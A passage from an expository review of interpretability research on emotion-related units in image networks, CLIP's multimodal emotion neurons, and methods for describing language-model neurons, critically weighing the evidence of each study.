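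Selectivity also increased from early to deep layers. In the third layer, the 100 pictures that most strongly activated the example "neutral" and "unpleasant" filters had ratings that only loosely matched those categories. By the sixth layer, an "unpleasant" filter's top 100 pictures were mostly ones that people had rated unpleasant. A network with random weights had low selectivity at every depth, and the trained network had clearly more selective filters than it did from about the fifth layer on. Liu and colleagues report similar findings for AlexNet.

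The comparison with untrained networks is more convincing than the counts in Zhou and colleagues' study because it shows a pattern that appears only with training. However, training on objects gives a network many new capacities, and the comparison doesn't show which one produces these preferences.

### Silencing and amplifying the filters

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the selected filters matter for recognising emotion. VGG-16 only classifies objects, so they replaced its last layer with one that outputs one of two labels, such as "unpleasant" or "not unpleasant", and trained only this layer on rated pictures. They set all the filters selective for one category in one layer to zero, or amplified them by making their output grow faster with their input.

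They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unpleasant pictures the network detects with the share of its "unpleasant" classifications that are correct. The table gives the largest effect they found in any layer.

| Pictures | Category | Intact | Silenced | Amplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| IAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
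| IAPS | Unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| NAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| NAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| NAPS | Unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Silencing the same number of random filters changed almost nothing, and amplifying random filters either helped slightly or did harm. The gains from amplifying the selected filters are small. Liu and colleagues tried many strengths and report the best one for each layer, so some of the gain may come from that choice.

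The losses from silencing are too large to dismiss in this way, but they may not mean that the network lost its information about emotion. The new last layer learned to combine the filters while all of them were working. Silencing every filter that is most active on unpleasant pictures will lower the total for "unpleasant", and the layer may stop giving that answer. Its F1 score would fall toward zero even if other filters could still separate the pictures. Random filters push the total both up and down, so silencing them would shift it less. Retraining the last layer after the silencing would show how much information remained, much as Donnelly and Roegiest's new probes did for sentiment.

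The experiment shows that a layer the researchers trained on emotion labels relies on these filters, but not that the original network used emotional information to recognise objects.

Other silencing experiments on image networks have had quite different results. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, deleted units that responded to only a few images, and object recognition improved slightly. Deleting less selective units made it significantly worse. The networks still did best with both kinds, so the selective units had some use. Liu and colleagues deleted whole groups of units chosen for the category they then tested, which makes a large effect more likely. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) argues that findings from different networks are hard to compare because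 they rely on different measures of selectivity. It also notes that units with high scores on one popular measure were not especially important to their networks' performance.

### What training on emotion labels adds

EmoNet did learn from emotion labels. In *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) retrained AlexNet, which had already learned to recognise objects, to sort images into 20 emotion categories. They report that it accurately distinguished 11 of them, and they validated it on more than 25,000 images and movies.

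EmoNet's outputs are labeled with emotions, so nobody has to search for the one that represents horror or romance. Liu and colleagues used only three broad categories, so they can't tell a filter for fear from one for disgust. This difference is partly due to their search method. Their object-trained network may well contain information that separates fear from disgust, since Kragel and colleagues could tell emotion categories apart by fitting a simple classifier to EmoNet's internal layers, especially the deeper ones. But EmoNet was trained on both objects and emotions, so that result alone can't settle whether a network trained only on objects contains this information.

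Networks with no emotion training provide a better comparison. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found that such networks account for more than half of the variance in people's emotional responses to images. A conference paper by Vessel and co-authors (2024) describes the method. The researchers took 180 networks trained only on standard vision tasks and, without changing their weights, fitted linear models from their activations to human ratings of valence, arousal and beauty. The images included objects, faces, landscapes and art.

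So a network can have much of the information that predicts how people will feel about a picture without being trained on emotion labels. Training on those labels clearly adds a built-in mapping from that information to named emotions. Conwell and colleagues still needed human ratings to fit their linear models, and each model used a large set of activations at once, so their result doesn't imply that any single neuron tracks valence.

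*Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* (2024) reports that the output layer of EmoNet, which was trained on emotion categories, also predicted ratings of valence and arousal, and that Kragel and colleagues took this to mean that such judgements may emerge from more detailed emotion categories. Researchers who use EmoNet now often treat a whole layer as the unit. For example, *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) fed it frames from a feature film and used all 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer to model the brain responses of 20 people who had watched the film.

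### Colour, faces and objects as alternative explanations

The main objection to all these findings is that the units may respond to things that happen to accompany an emotion. Unpleasant pictures may be darker or contain more snakes, and a network trained on objects would be expected to develop units that detect snakes.

Colour and layout can carry information about valence. *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World*, a post by the researchers behind the work, describes a model that uses colour proportions and composition to predict whether a photograph feels positive. Liu and colleagues excluded colour by converting every picture to greyscale. They also summarised each picture with GIST, a standard description of its coarse layout of edges and textures, and a classifier could not distinguish the emotion categories using this summary. Simple layout is therefore an unlikely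 explanation, although other low-level patterns could still play a part.

Zhou and colleagues matched the brightness and contrast of their photographs and removed the backgrounds. They also scrambled the faces, turned them upside down, or reversed light and dark. Accuracy fell below 20.2% in all three networks, close to the 16.67% expected from guessing. An upside-down face has the same overall brightness and texture as an upright one, so those properties can't explain the original accuracy. But turning a face over also moves the mouth to the top, so a classifier that relied on bright teeth in the lower half of the picture would fail too. The control therefore doesn't distinguish units that respond to happiness from units that respond to bared teeth.

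Liu and colleagues grouped their pictures by the objects in them and ran another analysis of variance, with object category and emotion category as factors. The filters responded more strongly to emotion than to object category, but in deeper layers the effect of emotion depended on the object category. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because some object categories contained few pictures. They also say that the influence of faces, and of whether a picture shows something alive, is hard to determine. Using two picture collections doesn't solve this problem, because if both place snakes among the unpleasant pictures, a filter that detects snakes will be counted as selective for unpleasant emotion.

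The cleanest way to separate an emotion from its usual objects is to keep the picture the same and vary the emotion. In *Interaction Between the Prefrontal and Visual Cortices Supports Subjective Fear*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Côté and colleagues (2023) did this by scanning the brains of 30 participants who strongly feared at least two of the animals in a set of photographs, and 30 who strongly feared none of them. They used activity in the brain's visual areas to try to predict how much each fearful participant feared each kind of animal.

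Predictions from the brains of the unafraid participants were just as accurate. Two image networks with no training on fear also predicted the fearful participants' ratings. The researchers conclude that the visual areas may represent neutral features, such as scales or shells, that commonly frightening animals share, and not the experience of fear. The two groups did differ in the exchange of information between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex.

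The same reasoning applies to the "unpleasant" filters in VGG-16, which has no counterpart to a prefrontal cortex and cannot be more or less afraid. Its filters would respond identically to a picture of a spider whether or not the person who rated it feared spiders. Of the four kinds of unit described earlier, the evidence supports cue units and perhaps units for a general concept of pleasantness, learned from what pleasant scenes have in common.

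*Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that separates visual features from the emotional value attached to them. It connects a VGG-16 trained on objects to a second module that learned from human ratings to predict how pleasant a scene is. The model initially gave a rating of about 5, the neutral midpoint, to a pattern shown at 13 orientations. After the researchers trained it to associate the pattern with an emotional value, its predictions changed, including for 11 orientations that had not appeared in the training.

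Training on captions can supply such values directly, unlike training on objects. Radwan found a valence axis in the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Images' positions along the axis correlated at 0.636 with human ratings of 11,811 images, while no random direction exceeded 0.112. Captions can name the emotion in a picture, so a network trained on them may learn to connect a clenched fist with an angry face even though the two look nothing alike.

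## Emotion neurons in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) describes dozens of emotion neurons in CLIP, the caption-trained network in which Radwan later found a valence axis. The researchers, at OpenAI, call such neurons multimodal because they respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One of them responds to smiling faces and also to pictures of words such as "joy". Findings from object-trained networks are weaker because a unit that responds to smiles may only detect bared teeth, but a filter for bared teeth would not respond to a printed word.

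### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same with a caption. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they looked for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term.

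They first tried to make the network predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow, since people can describe the same picture in many ways, so they switched to a matching task. At each training step, CLIP receives 32,768 images with their captions and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. It compares image i with caption j by the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ of their two lists of numbers. The loss for an image is

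lossᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability CLIP gives to the correct caption. The temperature τ, which CLIP also learns, sets how much a small difference in similarity changes this probability. A second loss does the same for each caption across all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

Suppose a batch contained only two photographs of the same woman in the same kitchen, one of her laughing, captioned "best news ever", and one of her crying, captioned "worst day ever". If the encoder represents only the woman and the kitchen, both captions match each photograph equally well, so the correct one gets a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the encoder also represents her expression, it might give the correct caption a scaled similarity of 5 and the wrong one 2, which raises the correct caption's probability to 95% and lowers the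 loss to 0.05. Goh and colleagues argue more generally that captioning requires emotional content, because a small change in someone's expression can completely change what a picture means.

CLIP counts as a network "never trained on emotion labels" only if captions don't count as labels. Nobody tagged its training images with emotions from a fixed list. But the search terms used to collect the images and captions included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, which must cover the common emotion words, so many of the captions will have named an emotion. Radford, Kim and colleagues point out that earlier researchers who trained networks on captions described their methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised or supervised. CLIP falls between VGG-16, which was trained on object labels, and EmoNet, which was trained on emotion labels.

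### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's image encoder, mostly in a mid-sized version called RN50x4. This version is convolutional, and they treat each filter as one neuron, as Liu and colleagues did. By that count, its last convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" leaves the text encoder aside at this stage, so a neuron described as responding to text responds to letters visible in a picture. CLIP's training pushes the two encoders to produce matching outputs for an image and its caption, but it doesn't obviously require a single neuron in the image encoder to respond to both a face and a printed word.

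The researchers first examined each neuron using its top-activating examples and two other methods. One was to make images of written English words and record which ones activated the neuron most. This works because CLIP learned to read to some extent, as Alec Radford was the first to notice.

The other method was feature visualization. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace it to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who defined the image to look for as

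x* = the image x, with ‖x‖ = ρ, that maximises h(x)

Here h(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, and ‖x‖ measures the overall size of the pixel values. Fixing ‖x‖ at ρ stops the method from increasing the activation just by turning up the contrast. The computer starts with an arbitrary image, calculates whether a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower the activation, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. After many repetitions, the image shows something that strongly activates the neuron. Chris Olah, a co-author of the CLIP study, combined several later refinements of this method in 2017.

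Feature visualization works badly for neurons that respond to several kinds of picture. The resulting image may mix a face with fragments of lettering, or show only the face even though the neuron also responds to words. Goh and colleagues therefore developed *faceted feature visualization*, which lets the researcher choose which kind of picture to generate, such as a face or text.

They first collect images of the chosen kind, such as faces, and train a linear probe on an early layer to distinguish them from ordinary photographs. The probe gives each neuron in that layer a weight, and w is the list of these weights. They then maximise

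f(g(x)) + Σᵢ wᵢ · gᵢ(x) · ∂f/∂gᵢ

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the early layer, and f computes the target neuron's activation from them, so the first term is ordinary feature visualization. In the second term, ∂f/∂gᵢ is how much the target neuron's activation would rise if early neuron i became slightly more active. Multiplying this by gᵢ gives a rough estimate of how much neuron i currently contributes, and wᵢ gives more weight to contributions typical of faces.

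With invented numbers, the face version of the happiness neuron might involve these three early neurons, each with an activation of 2.

| Early neuron responds to | Weight in the face probe | Effect on the happiness neuron | Added to the second term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upturned mouths | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Strokes of letters | −1 | 0.5 | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1 |
| Ears | 1 | 0 | 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 |

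Drawing a mouth raises the formula's score, lettering lowers it, and ears leave it unchanged because they don't affect the happiness neuron. A simpler formula that left out the effect on the target neuron would score ears and mouths equally. Goh and colleagues report that the simpler formula gave much worse images, and they think this is because it doesn't filter out irrelevant activations.

For emotion neurons, the face version showed expressions such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. The method tends to produce a face for any neuron when set to produce faces, so the evidence is the expression rather than the presence of a face. The researchers also had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and couldn't identify why.

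### Smiles, slang and jail cells

The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". The surprise neuron responds to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden, and to slang such as "OMG!" and "WTF". When the researchers used feature visualization to generate text for this neuron, they got similar words. Emotion neurons as a group also respond to body language, drawings, and animals' expressions.

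Some of these neurons respond to a wider range of images than others. One responds to silly expressions, but most strongly to the pouting "duckface" and the peace sign, so it may mostly detect those two poses. Another, which Radford, Kim and colleagues call the creative neuron, responds to art studios. A "positivity" neuron responds to pictures of the words "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although the researchers had selected English captions for training. They found no example of CLIP connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

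Some neurons help represent emotions but respond mainly to something else. One responds mainly to jails and prisoners but also helps represent the word "persecuted". Another responds most strongly to question marks and helps represent "curious". A search limited to neurons that respond most strongly to an emotion would miss both.

Goh and colleagues examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to more than one thing, though each thing made sense. The remaining 6% were not interpretable. The sample included neurons of every kind, from holidays to brands, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the emotion neurons have a single clear meaning.

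It can be hard to decide whether a neuron has one meaning. The happiness neuron counts as interpretable because a smile and the word "joy" share a subject, though they look different. One polysemantic neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share only a few letters. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest several possible causes, including that CLIP couldn't distinguish the concepts early in training and that packing them together saves space, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

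Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, got a less encouraging result from transformer versions of CLIP. They measured how each neuron changes CLIP's output through later attention heads, rather than what activates it. Each neuron had a significant effect of this kind on fewer than 2% of images. They described these effects in words and found that each neuron corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. They used such pairings to generate images that CLIP misclassified.

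The two studies used different architectures and measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. But they suggest that people who look at a neuron's top-activating images may settle on one theme and miss another concept that the neuron influences in the output.

### Labelling images without seeing the activation

A neuron's top-activating examples show only its strongest responses, so Goh and colleagues studied a neuron they named "mental illness" more carefully to see the rest of its range. It responds to words such as "depression", "lonely" and "stressed", to words about treatment, such as "therapy", and to insults such as "psycho". It responds more weakly to pictures of drugs and to sad or stressed faces.

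They divided the neuron's range, from its most negative value to its most positive, into equal intervals and sampled the same number of images from each. The network replaces negative values with zero, so they used the values from just before that step. Very high and very low values are rare, so filling the outermost intervals can mean checking millions of images. Nick Cammarata, who wrote the article's emotion sections, then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. He labelled more than 1,500 images for this plot and similar ones for other neurons.

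The strongest activations all came from images in categories related to unpleasant mental states, mainly mental illness. Some moderate activations came from images related to ordinary negative emotions such as sadness. Many images with negative activations showed pets, travel or sport, and those with the most negative activations showed exercise, sport and music events.

Hiding the activations from the people labeling the images helps prevent biased labels, since someone who knows that an image strongly activated a "mental illness" neuron may see illness in a tired face. It doesn't prevent bias in the categories, which the researchers chose with their hypothesis about the neuron in mind.

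The result also raises doubts about the neuron's name. Its values are highest for depression, lower for sadness, and lower still for pets and sport, which is roughly the order of a valence scale. "Mental illness" describes the top of the range, but a researcher who started with the middle of the range might have called it an unpleasantness neuron.

Another neuron in the study, for "East Africa", responded to quite different things at different activation strengths. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its moderate activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

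Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the plots show what a neuron's activations mean, but not how many relevant images it misses. Suppose 1,000 out of a million images show lonely people, and the neuron responds strongly to 50 of these and hardly at all to the other 950. A sample of strong activations could consist almost entirely of lonely people. A sample from around zero would contain only about one lonely person in a thousand images, so nobody would notice the 950 misses.

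### Writing an emotion as a sum of neurons

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can also recognise more obscure emotions. Goh and colleagues explain this by combination. If one neglects where things are in the picture, the score CLIP gives to a picture and a text is approximately

score = (image neurons · W · text numbers) / (length of the first list × length of the last list)

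W is a fixed table of weights learned in training. Multiplying W by a text's numbers gives one weight for each neuron in the image encoder. If a neuron's weight is positive, activity in that neuron makes the picture a better match for the text.

The researchers took emotion words from a feelings wheel, a psychologists' chart of emotions, and put each one into phrases such as "i am feeling jealous". They calculated the neuron weights for every phrase, then used sparse logistic regression to find the neurons that best distinguish one word's weights from those of the others. Like the L1 probe in the sentiment study, this method favours few inputs. Finally, they removed by hand any neurons that responded to pairs of words.

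| Emotion word | Sum of neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

Suppose the weights for "intimate" are 1 for the soft-smile neuron, 1 for the heart neuron and −1 for the sick neuron. A photograph of a couple embracing on a sofa might activate these neurons at 3, 2 and 0, giving a score of 3 + 2 − 0 = 5. If the same couple embrace beside a hospital bed, the sick neuron might rise to 4, lowering the score to 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. In its own announcement, OpenAI called CLIP's understanding of intimacy "reductive" because subtracting illness excludes tender moments with a sick loved one.

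That criticism may rest on too literal a reading of the minus sign. The regression is fitted to separate "intimate" from the other words on the wheel. If the sick neuron has a positive weight for several of those words, a low weight is a useful sign of "intimate", even if CLIP doesn't represent illness as the opposite of intimacy.

The sums are short partly because this method tends to drop redundant neurons. "Success + grumpy" is therefore a compact way to pick out "jealous", and other neurons may well contribute to CLIP's score.

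Goh and colleagues checked the sums by giving CLIP a blank picture and raising the activation of the top neuron in each sum. The score for the emotion word increased, which supports the approximate formula and shows that the neurons can influence the output. But the test changed only one neuron at a time and used no real photographs, so it doesn't show how much CLIP relies on each neuron when it matches a real photograph to text.

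They also used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for patterns across the weights of all the emotion words. This method rebuilds each word's weights by adding up varying amounts of a few shared patterns. With two patterns, they roughly recovered valence and arousal. With seven, they nearly recovered a familiar set of emotion groups: happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry. Instead of "disgusted", they found a group related to affection that included "loving" and "lonely".

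The match is less surprising given that the word list came from the same psychological tradition as the groups, and that the weights start from the text encoder, which learned from captions how people use these words. The patterns could therefore reflect how English speakers talk about emotions more than anything CLIP learned from faces.

### How far the names can be trusted

Goh and colleagues named the neurons after looking at hundreds of images and words that activated them. People who do this can see a theme that isn't really there, as in the BERT study that Sharkey and colleagues recounted. Goh and colleagues also searched for the text that best matches each neuron. They found phrases about smiles for the "happy" neuron and "omg!" for the "shocked" neuron. However, they say they hand-picked these examples from a set of 28, and the text for the neuron they call "evil" mentions anger at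 least as often as evil.

The test with words on a plain background is harder to explain as a researcher seeing happiness in a random collection of photographs, because a neuron labelled that way would be unlikely to respond to "joy" as well. So there is good evidence that the happiness neuron has something to do with happiness, but weaker evidence that it has to do *only* with happiness, because Goh and colleagues give no selectivity scores for the emotion neurons and made a blind-labelled plot for only one of them, "mental illness".

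"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" doesn't claim that these neurons detect what anyone feels. The neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, and a cue can mislead even when the neuron detects it correctly. A poster with the word "joy" on it doesn't make the person beside it joyful, and people smile without being happy. On facial expressions, the paper cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her co-authors that challenges inferring emotions from facial movements.

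Words written on a picture can override the rest of its content when CLIP classifies it. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. Adding "trash" to photographs of other things made a classifier built on CLIP label them as waste containers 95.4% of the time. The researchers didn't try this with emotions, but a crying face with "joy" written across it could plausibly activate the happiness neuron.

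In terms of the four kinds of unit described at the start, the emotion neurons are closer to a general concept than anything found in VGG-16, because they combine many cues that look nothing alike. It is uncertain whether they represent a general concept, since Goh and colleagues don't report whether the happiness neuron distinguishes "happy" from "not happy". The emotion vectors in Claude made that distinction only in late layers. Goh and colleagues compare the emotion neurons to topic features, which respond to things that tend to appear in the same context. They avoid the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into the neurons.

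OpenAI's announcement, *multimodal neurons*, compares CLIP's emotion neurons to neurons that researchers recorded in the medial temporal lobes of epilepsy patients. Some of the patients' neurons respond to emotions, and the best-known responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Sheridan Feucht, in her notes with Bau, finds the comparison a little odd. She argues that CLIP has to map images to meanings to match them with captions, and says that one of the scientists behind the original brain recordings now doubts that line of work.

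Another problem is that the network learns associations from web data that aren't part of the emotions themselves. In the sums for emotion words, "accepted" includes a neuron for LGBT symbols, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. "Embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, which is harmless but also isn't part of embarrassment. Another neuron responds to the words "horror" and "afraid", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". A researcher who tested it only with emotion words might report it as a fear neuron.

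To check that this association wasn't limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's activations for pictures of different words. They subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words, because any two pictures of black letters on white otherwise produce almost the same activations. After this correction, "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that doesn't contain "terror".

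A network can represent a concept without having a neuron for it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify their own photographs as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes from a particular neighbourhood. They never found a San Francisco neuron, or a sensible sum of neurons for the city, and suspect that the information is encoded as a direction or in some more complicated form. The same may be true of some emotions, so a list of CLIP's emotion neurons may omit emotions it can distinguish.

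Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, give another reason to look beyond neurons. They measured how precisely they could alter CLIP's output by changing a single unit, and found that only 10% to 15% of neurons and sparse-autoencoder features were steerable. The autoencoders still provided thousands more steerable units than the original neurons. The study doesn't single out emotion, but its results suggest that a neuron with a convincing name often won't give much control over the network.

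### Emotion in later CLIP-type models

More recent work tends to use CLIP's activations as a whole. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) uses CLIP to predict how people rated 1,544 images of built environments. The predictions accounted for 86.5% of the variation in valence ratings and 80.7% in arousal ratings. Images were also arranged more consistently by valence than by arousal in CLIP's activations, in line with the language-model results described earlier.

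Facial expressions presumably have little to do with ratings of buildings and rooms, so CLIP must contain other information that predicts how pleasant a scene is. The paper suggests that CLIP outperformed the image networks in the comparison, by more for valence than for arousal, because it was trained on captions. This is plausible because captions often contain praise or complaints. But the networks that Conwell and colleagues studied were trained only on standard vision tasks, so some of CLIP's success probably comes from ordinary visual information.

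Web captions may be a poor source for learning finer distinctions between facial expressions. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* that large collections of captioned faces contain little about emotion. CLIP's loss also treats every other caption in a batch as wrong for a given image. If one face is captioned "joyful grin" and another "broad smile", training pushes each face away from the other's caption, even though either caption would fit both faces.

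They therefore took more than 100,000 faces from films and had Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash write a caption for each, averaging 267 words, that described both the overall emotion and details such as raised eyebrows. They trained a CLIP-type model, EmoCapCLIP, on these captions, matching single sentences with parts of the face and no longer treating closely related captions as wrong matches. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on more than 20 benchmarks. Because EmoCapCLIP was trained on captions written to describe emotion, an emotion neuron in it would be much less surprising than the ones in CLIP.

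Other researchers have looked for emotion directions in models that join an image encoder to a language model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) derives a direction for each of six emotions from images. When the researchers converted these directions into words using the model's output layer, the highest-scoring words generally described the right emotion. Comparing the directions with small patches of a picture often highlighted the expressive parts of a face. The main axis of difference between the six directions matched human valence ratings fairly consistently, but its match with arousal ratings varied more across image sets.

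## Describing the neurons of language models, and the dispute over whether each has one meaning

Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's neurons using existing pictures that activated them strongly and computer-generated pictures designed to do the same. In a language model, existing examples mislead more easily, and an ideal input is hard to construct. Researchers have found partial substitutes for these methods. Since October 2026, they have also debated the more basic question of whether most neurons in a language model have a single meaning.

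### Constructing a text that activates a neuron

Feature visualization changes an image in many small steps, which isn't possible with text because text consists of tokens from a fixed list. A computer can calculate that a neuron would respond more if one of the numbers representing "sad" were slightly higher, but the changed numbers wouldn't correspond to any token.

Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. A search can instead start from any ten tokens and replace one at a time, with about 500,000 possible replacements at each step. The computer can use the calculation behind feature visualization to select promising replacements, try those, keep the best one and repeat. The resulting text may activate the neuron strongly and still be gibberish, in which case a researcher learns little from it about what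 the neuron does in ordinary text.

A newer approach is to have a language model write the text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a model a short description of a neuron and had it write passages to match. (Curt Tigges, who also led the work on the sentiment direction, and his co-authors are now at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks.) The passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They are readable, and they also test the description, since text written from a wrong description shouldn't activate the neuron. But the model will mostly write what the description covers, so if an "anger" neuron also responds to thunderstorms, this method probably won't reveal it.

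### Top examples that suggest the wrong meaning

Most searches therefore still begin with existing text. The best-known warning about this is "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in which people gave the same direction different meanings depending on the dataset. The same happened with single neurons. Part of the cause is that any ordinary collection of text contains only a small fraction of the sentences people could write.

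According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, one reason the field moved away from neurons was the finding that explanations of them change with the dataset. Suppose a neuron's strongest responses in a set of restaurant reviews all come from furious complaints. Someone who saw only the reviews would have no reason to doubt the name "anger". But the same neuron might respond most to lawsuits in an encyclopaedia and to sharp attacks on the king in a chess magazine, and someone who saw all three sets might call it a conflict neuron.

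Examples can also mislead because a language model predicts the next token. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have some unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The tool used to judge the examples missed the connection because it used only the text before each token. An emotion neuron could cause the same confusion if it responded just before an angry word instead of at the word itself.

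### Sparse probing

Researchers who have labelled text can skip the examples and measure how few neurons are enough to identify a category. Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied this method, called sparse probing, to language models in 2023. They fit a probe that could use at most k neurons, then varied k. This sets the limit directly, whereas the L1 penalty in the sentiment study only encouraged the probe to use few neurons.

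Suppose the best single neuron separates angry passages from other emotional ones 88% of the time, and the best ten neurons together do so 90% of the time. A researcher can then read anger off one neuron almost as well as off ten. If the single neuron managed only 62%, the information would be spread across several neurons. Neither result would show that the remaining neurons lack information about anger, a limit that Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion test demonstrated for sentiment.

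Gurnee and colleagues found clean examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition. Their results don't support a general answer, so a researcher has to check each emotion separately.

### How a language model describes a neuron

Sparse probing needs a labelled dataset for every concept, so researchers must choose the concepts in advance. To avoid this, they have one language model describe the neurons of another. Cammarata started a project of this kind at OpenAI, which published the results in 2023.

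1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the network and save the passages on which the neuron responds most strongly, with its activation at every token.
2. They show some of these passages to a second language model and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. They give the description to a model that hasn't seen the activations, along with new passages, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
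4. They compare the predictions with the real activations, usually by calculating the correlation between them.

If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

score = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0. The invented example below compares two descriptions of one neuron.

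| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "anger" | Predicted from "customer complaints" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "furious" in a complaint | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "refund" in a complaint | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| "furious" in a novel | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "river" in a novel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.30 | 0.90 |

"Anger" scores badly here because the test includes an angry passage from the novel that is not a complaint. Without that passage, the researcher would have had much less reason to prefer the right description, so how informative the score is depends on which passages are tested.

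Many studies now use an easier test than predicting an activation at every token. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network whose design lets only a few neurons in each group be active at once. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described 100 of the network's neurons, then used each description to sort 20 new examples into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is 43% better than its score for a standard network that predicts text equally well, which implies a score of around 61% for the standard network.

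Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but they used random text for comparison. The "anger" description in the table would probably do well on such a test, because few random passages are about furious characters in novels. For an emotion neuron, the useful comparison is with passages about other emotions.

### Searching the descriptions for emotion words

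Once every neuron has a description, a researcher can search the descriptions for "anger", "grief" or "joy" and get a list of candidates within seconds, without anyone tagging passages. The describing model learned to identify emotions by training on human writing, possibly including labelled data, so the search still depends on human judgement about emotions.

The closest published test concerns harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons without labelled examples, based on their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and what they add to a model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. They steered the models about as well as trained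 methods did. An emotion search might work about as well, but it could be harder because harmful text often contains distinctive vocabulary, while a character's unspoken grief doesn't.

Such a search will also miss neurons whose descriptions are correct but incomplete. A feed-forward neuron affects the network by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A description based on what activates the neuron can leave out what it adds. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. Its automated description doesn't mention "John". Similarly, a neuron could respond to cancelled flights and push the output towards angry words, but its description would mention only the flights.

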